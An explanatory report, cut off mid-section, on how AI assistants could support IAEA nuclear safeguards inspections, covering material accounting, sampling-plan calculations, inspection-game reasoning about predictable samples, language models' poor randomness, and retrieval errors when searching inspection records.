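# AI assistants for nuclear safeguards inspections: uses in material verification and the oversight they need

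## What a safeguards inspection has to establish

Nuclear safeguards are the measures by which an international body verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them worldwide. Its inspectors visit reactors, fuel plants and stores, and compare what they find with what the state has declared. Analysts at its headquarters in Vienna then use the results to work out what the IAEA can say about that state. Much of this work is reading lists and instruments and looking at pictures, and software can help with all of it. An AI assistant here means software that answers questions, reads documents or images, or carries out steps at an inspector's request. Artificial intelligence is now one of six strategic initiatives of the Department of Safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026).

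### Who inspects whom

An inspector's right to enter a plant comes from an agreement between the IAEA and the state. The IAEA distinguishes three types in its 2017 guide for designers of fuel fabrication plants. Most states have a comprehensive agreement, which applies safeguards to all nuclear material on their territory or under their control. India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, which cover only particular material and facilities. The five nuclear-weapon states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the UK and the USA) have voluntary offer agreements. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that the IAEA draws its conclusions in these states about selected facilities only. A state can also sign an additional protocol, which requires it to report more and lets inspectors into more places, normally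 at 24 hours' notice.

The plant's operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and a national or regional authority sends them to the IAEA as the state's declaration of what material it holds, where and in what form. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA then looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Plant inspections mostly serve the first two purposes.

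The process ends in a safeguards conclusion, a formal finding about whether the state's material remains in peaceful use. The strongest version, the "broader conclusion", covers all nuclear material in a state and requires both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. In a statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors on the results for 2025, the EU (2026) counted 75 states with a broader conclusion and 63 more still under evaluation. The IAEA could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. In January 2026 it warned Iran that without declarations, reports and access it would be unable to conclude that there had been no diversion, according to its report on the country (IAEA, 2026). The warning is weaker than an accusation, because missing evidence leaves the IAEA unable to find either that material was diverted or that it was not.

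### Diversion and the significant quantity

Diversion means taking declared material out of peaceful use. A state could remove a large amount at once or small amounts over a year. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists the ways it could conceal this: falsifying records, tampering with cameras, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another site until the inspection is over. Inspectors therefore can't assume that the records are accurate or that a store that looks full holds the material declared.

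To judge how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The *Glossary* lists significant quantities and gives estimates of how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal weapon components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
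|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Enrichment is the share of uranium that is the isotope uranium-235. At 4%, a typical level for reactor fuel, 1,875 kg of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235, and a state would still have to enrich the uranium further before it could make a weapon. For this reason, the threshold quantity is larger than for highly enriched uranium, and inspectors have more time to detect a diversion.

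The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the significant quantity is a planning value for inspections and includes unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacture. People often call it the minimum needed for a bomb, but 8 kg is not a physical threshold.

### One inspection of a fuel plant

A nuclear fuel plant may, for example, receive low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders and turn it into powder, then pellets, rods and finished fuel assemblies. Once a year the operator takes a physical inventory by emptying the process lines as far as possible, then weighing, measuring and recording the material. IAEA inspectors then visit to verify the inventory.

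*Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (IAEA, 2014) describes the pattern of preparation for an inspection. Notice usually goes out a week ahead. The operator supplies a list of inventory items, ideally as a data file the day before, so that the inspectors can sort the items into strata (groups of similar items, such as cylinders of one type). At an opening meeting, everyone agrees on the order of work. For instance, the operator may want the feed material verified first so that production can resume.

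**Books against inventory.** The inspectors check the plant's ledger against shipping papers, weighing records and the reports that the state has sent to Vienna. Then comes the central calculation, the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero when material stays in sealed, countable items, and any other value means a mistake or something worse, such as diversion. MUF is almost never zero in plants that handle loose powder, because scales and laboratory methods have errors and some uranium stays behind in pipes and filters.

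For uranium fuel fabrication, the *Glossary* gives an expected uncertainty of 0.3% when a plant closes its balance. Suppose a plant processes 300 tonnes of uranium at 4% in a year, which is 12,000 kg of uranium-235. One standard deviation is then 36 kg. In about one year in twenty, a plant of this size from which nothing had been diverted would show a gain or loss of more than about 72 kg, which is nearly a significant quantity. The 0.3% is based on operating experience in the 1970s, and a good modern plant may do better, but a large plant's accounts can't establish on their own whether material has been diverted, so inspectors also have to examine the material itself.

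Inspectors walk through the storage areas with the inventory list and a map, counting items and reading their tags. This reveals a missing fuel assembly but not a dummy with a copied serial number.

Measuring every item would take too long, so the inspectors measure a random sample from each stratum. They use a formula to calculate the sample size for a chosen detection probability, which is the chance of finding at least one defect if someone has diverted a stated amount of material. A defect is an item whose actual content differs from its declared content.

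Inspectors measure nuclear material to find three kinds of defect, which call for different instruments. An empty cylinder standing in for a full one is a gross defect, and a handheld gamma-ray monitor or a scale may be enough to expose it. An assembly with some of its rods removed has a partial defect. To find it, inspectors can put a collar-shaped neutron detector around the assembly to measure its uranium-235, and run a probe along it to find how much of its length contains fuel. These are forms of nondestructive assay, which means measuring an item's content from outside, usually by its gamma rays or neutrons. A bias defect is a small shortfall repeated many times, and finding it generally takes laboratory chemistry. The operator draws the laboratory samples while the inspectors watch, and part of each sample can stay at the plant under an IAEA seal in case of a dispute.

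**Seals and cameras.** A seal is a numbered device that shows whether anyone has opened a container since its last verification. If the seal on a cylinder is intact and its number matches the records, inspectors may not need to measure that cylinder again. Cameras serve a similar purpose for rooms and transfer routes, provided that someone reviews the pictures and nothing has blocked the lens. The IAEA calls the result "continuity of knowledge". It greatly reduces the need for remeasurement, but it depends on the original measurement having been right.

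One annual visit would leave eleven months without an inspection, so the IAEA adds random inspections at many fuel plants, typically with less than 48 hours' notice. The operator files a declaration every day, usually to a secure electronic mailbox, and holds received or outgoing items for an agreed period, normally one to three working days, so that inspectors have time to arrive and check them. Operators could hide missing material by borrowing from another plant, so the IAEA can inspect several plants at once.

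Evaluation continues in Vienna after the inspectors leave. When the laboratory results arrive, evaluators compare them with the declared values and test the material unaccounted for (MUF) against its uncertainty. The IAEA then sends the state separate statements on the inspection's results and the IAEA's conclusions. Evaluators also consider the plant's results alongside everything else known about the country, such as satellite images.

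The 2014 guide describes a case in which laboratory analysis of a sample from one plant disagreed with the operator's declared amount. The national authority had taken its own sample from the same batch, and the IAEA asked for that result before opening the archived sample. The discrepancy arose because the plant had declared a nominal value where it should have used a measured one. The guide gives the example of an operator who starts with powder at 4% and writes down 4% for the pellets without measuring them. This practice is sloppy, and the discrepancy it causes looks at first just like one that matters.

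### The workload and the money

The latest workload figures come from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), a news report on a video that the IAEA showed in November. In 2025 the IAEA made just under 3,000 in-field verifications across 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals. It also operated nearly 1,400 cameras, collected almost 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Inspectors probably didn't visit all 191 states, because 191 is also the number of states that had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, by the IAEA's count.

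The term "in-field verifications" covers inspections, checks of a plant's design and visits under the additional protocol, and these vary widely in size. The IAEA estimates that verifying the physical inventory at a large facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days.

The IAEA's reported inspection figures barely changed between 2018 and 2023. Massimo Aparo, the head of the Department of Safeguards, reported over 3,000 verifications and nearly 14,000 days in the field for 2018, with a staff of more than 900 (Aparo, in *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*). Nuclear Engineering International reported more than 3,000 verifications and over 14,000 days for 2023. Yet the IAEA's January 2026 priorities document describes a rising workload. Some of the increase must come from the growing stock of material and from preparing for new kinds of facility, such as small modular reactors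 and reactors at sea, rather than from more visits. The number of visits may also be flat because the staff can't make more of them.

Money is also tight. In the same document, the IAEA refers to "strained budgets" and asks for help in preserving what experienced people know, because staff turn over. Aparo, quoted by Madden (2026) in *Viewpoint*, called the operating environment more financially strained than ever. The regular budget pays for inspections, but new capabilities, including AI tools, depend heavily on voluntary contributions from member states and other partners. The IAEA lists analytics tools that include machine learning, and the training staff need to understand them, among the 17 capabilities that most need outside support.

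### Classifiers and language models

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories using a rule it learns from examples. Developers collect inputs with known answers, such as camera frames that a person has marked "cask" or "no cask", and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches most of the marks. The classifier then gives each new frame a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which frames go to an inspector. A lower threshold means fewer missed casks but more false alarms. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces 52,560 a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 525 useless alerts a year from one camera and over 700,000 from 1,400 cameras. Because known diversions are very rare, developers have to train on normal operations and staged events. Good results on those may not carry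 over to a plant with different lighting or to a person who is trying to fool the camera.

A language model is a machine-learning system trained on text that replies to a prompt by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Further training makes it follow instructions, and current models also read images, write and run code, and work through long tasks using other software. The problem for an inspector is hallucination, in which the model produces a plausible statement that its sources do not support. Such a statement looks the same as a correct one. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first fetches passages from a chosen set of documents, such as a plant's past inspection reports, and the model bases its answer on them. The inspector can then check the answer against the passages. This makes errors rarer and easier to find, but the search can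 still fetch an outdated report, and the model can still misread the right one.

### Arithmetic, perception and judgment

Closing the material balance, matching a shipper's figures with a receiver's, calculating a sample size and testing the MUF against its uncertainty are all arithmetic. Ordinary software does these calculations exactly and the same way every time, so there is little reason to use a language model for them. A language model may well be useful one step earlier, for extracting the numbers from scanned shipping papers in several formats and languages. The danger there is that it misreads a digit and the software then uses the wrong number in its calculations.

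Reading a tag, spotting a cask in a frame, noticing that a seal looks wrong and recognising the pattern of a gamma-ray spectrum are perception tasks. The case for machine learning looks strongest here because the volume of data is large, human attention flags, and testers can measure a classifier's error rate on items whose answers they already know. Such testing is harder than it sounds, for the reason given above, but these tasks at least have right answers to test against.

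Other tasks require judgment. These include deciding whether an operator's explanation is credible, whether a blocked camera is an isolated accident or part of a pattern, and whether the evidence as a whole supports a conclusion about the state, which the IAEA's rules leave to people. There are no verified answers to test a machine against on these questions, so nobody can reliably estimate its error rate. An assistant can still collect the records, find similar cases and draft the question to the operator. With the disputed sample, software could have flagged the difference between the laboratory result and the ledger, and pointed out that the national authority had its own result. Someone at the IAEA still had to decide that the nominal value was a shortcut rather than an attempt to hide something.

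## Drawing up the sampling plan

A sampling plan sets how many items inspectors will measure in each stratum and which instruments they will use. The IAEA already has software for the arithmetic. An assistant could prepare the inputs and revise the plan when conditions at the plant prevent inspectors from following it. It could also make the plan ineffective while the screen still shows a 90% detection probability, so the calculation is worth following step by step.

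### Deriving the sample size

Suppose the operator has falsified D of the N items in a stratum, and the inspectors pick n items at random and measure them. With one falsified item, the chance of missing it is (N − n)/N, which is just the share of items that nobody measures. With two, the sample has to miss both:

(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1)

Every further defect adds a factor, and each factor is a little smaller than the one before it. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. It is exact but awkward to solve for n, so the IAEA treats all the factors as equal to the first. If β is the chance of missing the diversion that the IAEA will accept, then

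β = (1 − n/N)^D

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives this as the basic formula for each stratum. D is the goal amount, here one significant quantity, divided by the average content of an item.

Because the real factors shrink, the formula slightly overstates the chance of a miss and so gives a slightly larger number of measurements than necessary. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation needs the same number of samples or up to three fewer in every case that matters for safeguards.

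The *Glossary* gives 20%, 50% and 90% as the common low, medium and high settings for the detection probability, 1 − β. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training module from Los Alamos National Laboratory, assigns the high level to plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the medium level to low-enriched uranium, and the low level to checks of the seals on low-enriched uranium.

### One hundred cylinders

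Take a store of 100 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. Each holds about 1,540 kg of uranium at 4.5% enrichment, which is 69 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 75 kg, and 75/69 is 1.087. One cylinder isn't quite enough, so the operator has to falsify two. For a 90% detection probability,

n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/2)) = 68.4, rounded up to 69

There is no slack in this number. By the exact calculation, 69 cylinders give a detection probability of 90.6%, and 68 give 89.98%.

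If the same 100 containers held 5 kg each, the operator would have to falsify 15 of them. A random sample would then be much more likely to include at least one falsified container, so inspectors would need to sample only 15.

| Uranium-235 per item | Defects needed | Sample for 20% | Sample for 50% | Sample for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 kg | 2 | 11 | 30 | 69 |
| 5 kg | 15 | 2 | 5 | 15 |

Geist gives an example close to the lower row, a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies of 5.2 kg each. At the medium level, inspectors count all 100 assemblies and measure five. Under Geist's list, the heavy cylinders would also get the medium level, so 30 measurements might be enough in practice.

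The sample size for the heavy cylinders depends on a rounding rule, and the IAEA has published two. The *Safeguards Technical Manual* (IAEA, 1982) rounds up only the final sample size, n. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary rounds D up to the next whole number, and the 2022 edition rounds up both D and n. For the heavy cylinders, where D is 1.087, the old rule gives 88 cylinders and the current rule gives 69. The choice matters little for small items. In a 1982 example with 360 containers of 0.375 kg of plutonium each, the old rule gives 48 measurements and the new one would give 46. But an assistant that answers from a library of IAEA documents could retrieve the 1982 manual, return 88 for the heavy cylinders and cite a genuine source for it.

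The old rule has some justification, though. An operator who empties one cylinder has 69 kg and needs only 6 kg more, which could be taken from a second cylinder by removing about 9% of its contents. A handheld monitor that can only tell full cylinders from empty ones would miss that shortfall, so inspectors using it would detect the diversion only if their sample included the empty cylinder. A sample of 69 cylinders has a 69% chance of including it, and a sample of 88 has an 88% chance. Rounding D up to 2 is safe only if the inspectors' instruments can recognise both defects.

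### Matching instruments to defects

An operator can evade a crude instrument by taking less from each cylinder, but then has to tamper with more cylinders. Taking a fifth of the content (13.8 kg) from each means falsifying six cylinders, and 32 random measurements have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Taking a twentieth means falsifying 22, and ten measurements give the same chance. Inspectors therefore have to measure fewer items to detect smaller defects, but they need a more accurate instrument.

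Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann build a plan on this trade-off in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*. Their method starts from the basic formula and adds the probability that an instrument correctly classifies a defect of a given size. An instrument misses shortfalls smaller than roughly one standard deviation of its error, so inspectors have to check for those in a smaller sample with a more accurate instrument.

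Suppose an instrument's error has a standard deviation of 5% and inspectors reject any cylinder that measures more than 15% below its declared content. They will catch a shortfall of one half almost every time, a shortfall of 15% half the time, and a shortfall of 5% only about one time in 40. This instrument would be of very little use on the ten cylinders in the last example.

Geist matches the instruments to three types of defect. For a gross defect, the instrument only has to show whether nuclear material is present. For a partial defect, it has to show whether the amount agrees with the declaration to within 1–10%. For a bias defect, the agreement has to be better than 1%, which requires laboratory analysis and is possible only where inspectors can remove a small sample of the material. At a power reactor, where the fuel is in sealed assemblies, inspectors typically look only for gross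 defects.

The IAEA's software divides the total among these methods. In Geist's example, a stratum has 200 items of 5 kg each, the detection probability is 50%, and the instruments have uncertainties of 5% for partial defects and 1% for bias defects. The software assigns six measurements to gross defects, three to partial defects and one to bias defects. These add up to ten, the same total the basic formula gives.

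### What an assistant could take over

Before anyone can use the formula, someone has to sort the declared inventory into strata. This is tedious work on long lists, and it suits an assistant. For *Hey Inspecta!* (2021), Smartt, Gastelum and colleagues interviewed eight former inspectors and other experts about a planned assistant at Sandia National Laboratories. More than one described checking lists and auditing records as tedious, difficult or prone to error. The paper sets out requirements for a prototype and describes no function for drawing up sampling plans.

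Averaging across a stratum can hide the items that matter. Suppose ten of the 100 cylinders hold 76 kg of uranium-235 each and the other 90 hold 68.2 kg each. The average is still 69 kg, so D is still 2 and the sample is still 69 cylinders. But each heavy cylinder contains a full significant quantity, so the operator needs to divert only one, and the probability of detecting that is 69%. Putting the heavy cylinders in their own stratum fixes the problem with only two more measurements. Inspectors measure nine of the ten heavy cylinders and 62 of the other 90, for a total of 71.

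IAEA statisticians have long known about this weakness. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, examined how unequal weights change the detection probability and how to adjust the sample. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, returned to the problem with a model of an operator who empties as few items as possible. An assistant that proposes strata should therefore show the weight of the heaviest item in each stratum next to the average weight. It also needs correct weights to start from, and the declaration may contain errors.

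Splitting a diversion among strata doesn't help the operator much. The 1982 manual gives the example of a fuel plant with seven strata, where each sample is large enough to detect the whole goal amount with 95% probability if all of it came from that stratum. In one of the manual's three scenarios for a split diversion, the operator takes 600 kg of uranium from each of two strata and the remaining 300 kg from three others. The inspectors have at least a 30% chance of missing the diversion in any one stratum, but it goes undetected only if they miss it in all of them, and the chance of that is 4.4%.

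**Running the calculation.** Tested code should calculate the sample size, as it should the rest of an inspection's arithmetic. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, warns that approximations used in nuclear material audits can understate or overstate the required sample, and provides tables of exact sizes. A modern computer can do the exact calculation instantly, so the model only needs to pass the right numbers to the code.

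Even correct code gives a wrong result if the model enters a wrong number. If the model misreads 69 kg as 6.9 kg, D becomes 11 and the sample drops to 19. The screen would then show a 90% detection probability when the actual probability is about 35%. An inspector has a fair chance of catching the mistake if the screen shows "average content: 6.9 kg" next to a list of full transport cylinders, but almost none if it shows only "measure 19 cylinders". The display should therefore include the number of items, the average content, the goal amount, β, D before and after rounding, and the version of the formula.

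**Drawing the items.** The 1982 manual has instructions for drawing a random sample with a table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer. A language model is worse at this than any of them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. In related tests, they tried six corrections to the prompt and had the model follow a sampling algorithm step by step, but none of this solved the problem. The algorithm failed because it needs a random number to start from, and the model's number isn't random.

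Newer models have the same fault. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three of Google's Gemini 3 models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, in 1,024 separate calls per model. An attacker who always picked the server a model inspected least would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. If the choices were truly random, the attacker's success rate could not exceed 75%, even after studying the pattern of inspections.

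Many models also tend to pick the same numbers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), 7 was the most common choice between 1 and 10 in 28 of 33 combinations of model and test condition. An operator might therefore learn something about an IAEA assistant's picks by asking a public chatbot to choose numbers.

In these experiments the model mostly gave one number per call, but a sampling plan needs a list. Gu and colleagues found that when a model could see all its earlier picks, it came reasonably close to an even spread over the digits 0 to 9. That is better, but the model tended to jump away from its latest pick, so its picks still followed a pattern. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is for the model to write code that calls a random-number library. Anyone who learns the starting number of an ordinary simulation library can reproduce the whole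 list, so inspectors need a generator designed for security. They should run it only after the operator has handed over the final inventory.

Suppose the inspectors are on site and the operator reports that 12 of the 100 cylinders are out of reach behind other equipment. An assistant that draws the 69 from the remaining 88 would report a higher detection probability than before, 95.5%, because it is sampling a larger share of a smaller group. But if two defects are among the 12 blocked cylinders, the probability of detecting them is zero.

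A better response is to make the 12 cylinders a separate stratum, which requires nine measurements, and to ask the operator to clear access to nine that the code picks at random. If that isn't possible, intact seals may make up for some of the missing measurements, and the inspectors have to record the rest as unverified. Inspectors should ask which cylinders are inaccessible before they reveal the selection, since an operator who has seen the list could claim that the cylinders it wants to hide are unreachable.

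The *Glossary* names two kinds of plan that an assistant could recalculate quickly. An "optimized" plan sets the sample size within limits on how many measurements of each type inspectors can make. A "follow-up" plan sets additional sampling after inspectors find a defect.

### When a check misses defects

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every defect they measure. Detection requires inspectors both to select a defective item and to identify it as defective, and the *Glossary* separates the probabilities of these two steps.

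Suppose the inspectors follow the 69-cylinder plan, but one step in the process misses 10% of the defects in the sample. The step could be the measurement itself, or software that reads the instrument's display and occasionally records the declared value instead of the measured one. With two defects in the store, there are three possible outcomes of the draw:

| Defects in the sample | Probability | Chance that inspectors miss all of them |
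|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 43.2% | 10% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 1% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 14.2% chance of missing the diversion, so the chance of detecting it falls from about 91% to 86%. Inspectors could get back to 90% by measuring 76 cylinders, seven more than they would need without the 10% error rate in one step.

The effect could be worse than the table shows, because the 1% in the last row is correct only if the two misses are independent. Software often fails in the same way on similar inputs. If whatever hides one defect always hides the other, detection falls to about 82%. It can fall much further if the operator knows what causes the failure. For example, if the software misreads smudged labels, the operator can smudge the labels on the two falsified cylinders.

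### When the operator can predict the sample

Suppose a model trained on past inspections rates 20 of the 100 cylinders as low risk and drops them from the plan. The code then calculates a sample of 55 for the other 80. The inspectors make 14 fewer measurements than they would if all 100 were included, and the screen still shows a 90% detection probability.

If the operator had falsified two cylinders at random without knowing about the exclusion, the real detection probability would be 80%, a noticeable but perhaps tolerable loss. But an operator who can predict which 20 cylinders the model leaves out will put the defects there, reducing the detection probability to zero. Predicting this may not be hard, because the operator watches the inspectors work every year and will notice if they never measure the oldest row.

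The problem would not show up in the model's own records. Inspectors cannot find defects in cylinders they do not measure, so each inspection adds another year without recorded defects to the excluded group's history, and the model's confidence in excluding that group increases.

Inspection games are the branch of game theory that deals with this situation. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) models the inspector and the inspected party as two players, because a violator plans strategically. The ideal inspection scheme induces legal behaviour. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents the problem as an extension of ordinary statistical testing, which can treat defects as though they arose by chance. In the game, the operator decides where to put the defects and takes the inspector's plan into account.

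A small example shows why random selection is best. Suppose the operator needs to falsify only one of the 100 cylinders and the inspectors can measure 69. The inspectors can give some cylinders a higher chance of selection than others, but the chances must average 69%. An operator who knows these chances will falsify the cylinder least likely to be selected. The inspectors therefore do best by giving every cylinder a 69% chance, because raising the chance for one would lower it for at least one other, and the operator would falsify that one.

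The detection probability also affects whether an operator decides to divert at all. In the simplest model, the operator compares the gain from an undetected diversion with the loss from a detected one. At a detection probability of 90%, diverting is worthwhile only if the gain is more than nine times the loss. At 50%, the gain only has to be larger than the loss. Nobody can put reliable numbers on a state's gains and losses, but whatever they are, diverting from the excluded cylinders carries no risk from the measurements, because the detection probability there drops to zero.

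The same reasoning applies to inspection dates. The standard safeguards agreement lets the IAEA carry out some routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) analysed the timing of unannounced inspections between the regular ones as a game. The inspector's best strategy was the same in two versions with different rules about when the players make their decisions, but the operator's best strategy differed. If an assistant scheduled visits only to save on travel, operators might learn the pattern and predict when inspectors would come.

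### Combining risk and chance

Some items in a plant can have a higher chance of selection than others, and the formula already favours those with more material. In the 1982 fuel plant, inspectors sample 3.9% of the containers holding 20 kg of uranium and 1.0% of those holding 5 kg. The manual compares these samples with ones from a game in which the operator picks the best items to falsify and the inspector tries to limit the damage. The results are almost identical, with 479 measurements against 470 in one stratum and 477 against 475 in another. The operator gains nothing by knowing these weights, because the containers that hold four times as much uranium are also about four times as likely to be sampled.

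There is also a reasonable case for using other information inspectors have about the items. A cylinder with a corrected weight record or a damaged seal, for example, probably deserves a look. Using risk scores to add items to the sample is much safer than using them to remove items.

The table compares four plans for the 100 cylinders, using the exact calculation for two defects that the instruments can recognise. The last column is for an operator who knows everything about the plan except the random numbers.

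| Plan | Cylinders measured | Detection in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from all 100 | 69 | 90.6% |
| Exclude 20 as low risk, random sample from the other 80 | 55 | 0% |
| Measure 20 flagged as high risk, plus a random 49 of the other 80 | 69 | 85.3% |
| Measure 20 flagged as high risk, plus a random 55 of the other 80 | 75 | 90.5% |

The last plan looks like the best use of a risk model. It requires six more measurements than pure random sampling, but inspectors are certain to measure any defect among the flagged cylinders, and the probability of detection stays above 90% even if the flags are worthless. The third plan requires no extra measurements but lowers the probability of detection by about five percentage points in the worst case, which might be acceptable where the evidence behind the flags is strong.

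A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives auditors a precedent for relying on prior information. It contains sampling plans with low, middle and high levels of trust, and higher trust means a smaller sample. Reducing the sample this way is less dangerous than excluding particular items, provided the draw stays random and every item can still be selected. However, it lowers the detection probability against an operator who has earned trust in order to abuse it, so a person should set the trust level and record the reasons.

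The random part of the plan also lets the IAEA test the risk model. Measuring a random sample of unflagged cylinders gives inspectors a regular estimate of how often the model overlooks ordinary discrepancies, such as a wrong weight or a mislabelled cylinder, which they couldn't get from flagged cylinders alone. The sample can't show how well the model would recognise a deliberate diversion, because the IAEA has so few confirmed cases for comparison.

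## Searching accounting records and past inspections

Before visiting a fuel plant, an inspector reads the IAEA's existing records on it. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the state sends inventory change reports that list receipts, shipments and losses within 30 days of the end of the month in which the changes happened. After each physical inventory, it sends a list of all the material present and a material balance report for the period. The IAEA also has the plant's design information, which covers where the operator stores and measures material and how it moves through the building. Other records include the results of earlier inspections and letters about discrepancies that nobody has explained yet.

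During the visit, inspectors' questions become more specific. If a cylinder's measured weight differs from the inventory list, an inspector may want to know whether the operator has corrected that weight before, or whether a colleague had the same problem three years ago. The answer might be in a scanned letter in another language. An assistant that found the right letter in a minute would be very useful.

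### How one wrong record changes the balance

Suppose a fuel plant takes its physical inventory on 31 December, and the year's records give these figures:

| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 40,000 |
| Receipts | + 300,000 |
| Shipments of finished fuel | − 297,600 |
| Measured waste | − 300 |
| Inventory according to the books | 42,100 |
| Closing inventory as measured | 41,950 |
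| Material unaccounted for (MUF) | 150 |

At 4% enrichment, 150 kg of uranium contains 6 kg of uranium-235. One standard deviation for a plant of this size is about 36 kg of uranium-235, so the result is unremarkable.

Suppose the state's original report listed a cylinder containing 1,500 kg of uranium as arriving on 31 December, and a later correction changed the date to 2 January. An assistant that retrieves the original report will put the receipts at 301,500 kg. The MUF rises to 1,650 kg of uranium, or 66 kg of uranium-235, and the inspectors start looking for a cylinder that didn't arrive until the following year.

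The opposite mistake is worse because it can hide a real loss. If 1,500 kg of uranium had disappeared and the assistant left one cylinder out of the receipts, the MUF would be only 150 kg, which would look harmless.

Totals like these should come from a database query, which can pick up every entry because accounting reports have fixed fields. If all the feed came in cylinders of this size, the plant received 200 of them. A document search that fetches the ten best-matching passages would find only a few of those receipts. A language model can turn the inspector's question into a query, as long as the inspector can see the query and check that it covers the right plant and dates. Document search is better for questions whose answers are written in prose, such as why a weight changed or what the operator promised to fix.

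### From a question to a cited answer

Before a retrieval-augmented generation system can answer questions, software must index the documents. It turns each document into text, using optical character recognition for scans, and splits the text into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. It labels each passage with the document's number, revision, date and page. An embedding model then converts the passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages about similar things get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors and labels in the index.

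When the inspector asks something, the embedding model converts the question into a vector too, and the software compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If each vector had only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96 with a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.60 with a passage at (0, 1), so the first passage would rank higher. The software puts the question and the top few passages into the prompt, with an instruction to answer only from those passages and cite them. The language model writes an answer, and the software turns the citations into links.

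Building a retrieval index takes much less computing than training a model on the documents, and people can add or remove documents at any time, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report by Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024). The report claims only that retrieval can "at least partially" mitigate hallucination.

Vector search is good at matching "weight correction" with "revised net mass" but bad at telling cylinder 10473 from cylinder 10478, because two sentences that differ by one digit get almost the same vector. Keyword search can tell the two cylinders apart but misses records that use different wording. As Parada and colleagues point out, the searches that IAEA analysts run on scientific publications depend on each term appearing in the text. A records assistant should use both methods and require an exact match for any item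 number.

### Where the steps fail

Suppose an inspector asks what enrichment the IAEA measured for cylinder 10473 at the last inspection. The scanned page has 4.45%, but the character recognition software reads it as 4.95%. The search finds the right passage, the model copies the number correctly from the text, and the link opens the right page. The inspector can catch the error only by looking at the page image, so the assistant should show it next to the answer. For a column of weights, software can also check for misread numbers by adding up the entries and comparing the sum with the printed total.

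Splitting the text can also introduce errors. If a table runs over two pages, the second passage may contain rows without their headings, so the model could mistake the declared values for the measured ones. Its answer would then always match the declaration, even when the cylinder is defective.

When an operator corrects an accounting report, the original and the correction are almost identical, so a similarity search gives them almost identical scores and doesn't favour the newer one. Each passage therefore needs a label that marks it as current or superseded, and the search should return only current versions unless the inspector asks for the others. The old versions should be kept because inspectors need to see the history of corrections. For example, three corrections to the same weight in the month before an inspection should prompt questions.

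A missed passage is the hardest search failure to notice. Suppose the plant has had four unexplained discrepancies with its feed cylinders, and the search has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all four is 0.9^4, or about 66%, and an inspector who gets only three results has no reason to suspect a fourth.

If the search finds nothing, the model may answer that the plant has had no discrepancies, a claim for which it has no page to cite. It should say that it found no matching record and list the inspections that the index covers. An inspector who knows that a team visited in 2023 can then see that the 2023 report is missing from the list.

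An assistant's summary can claim more than its source supports. An inspection report might record that the operator blamed a discrepancy on a nominal value, as in the disputed sample from the IAEA's 2014 guide. If the assistant summarises this as "a nominal value caused the discrepancy", it presents the operator's explanation as a finding. The explanation may well be true, and the assistant's link leads to a real page about the right sample, but that page only shows what the operator told the inspectors.

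### A link for every figure

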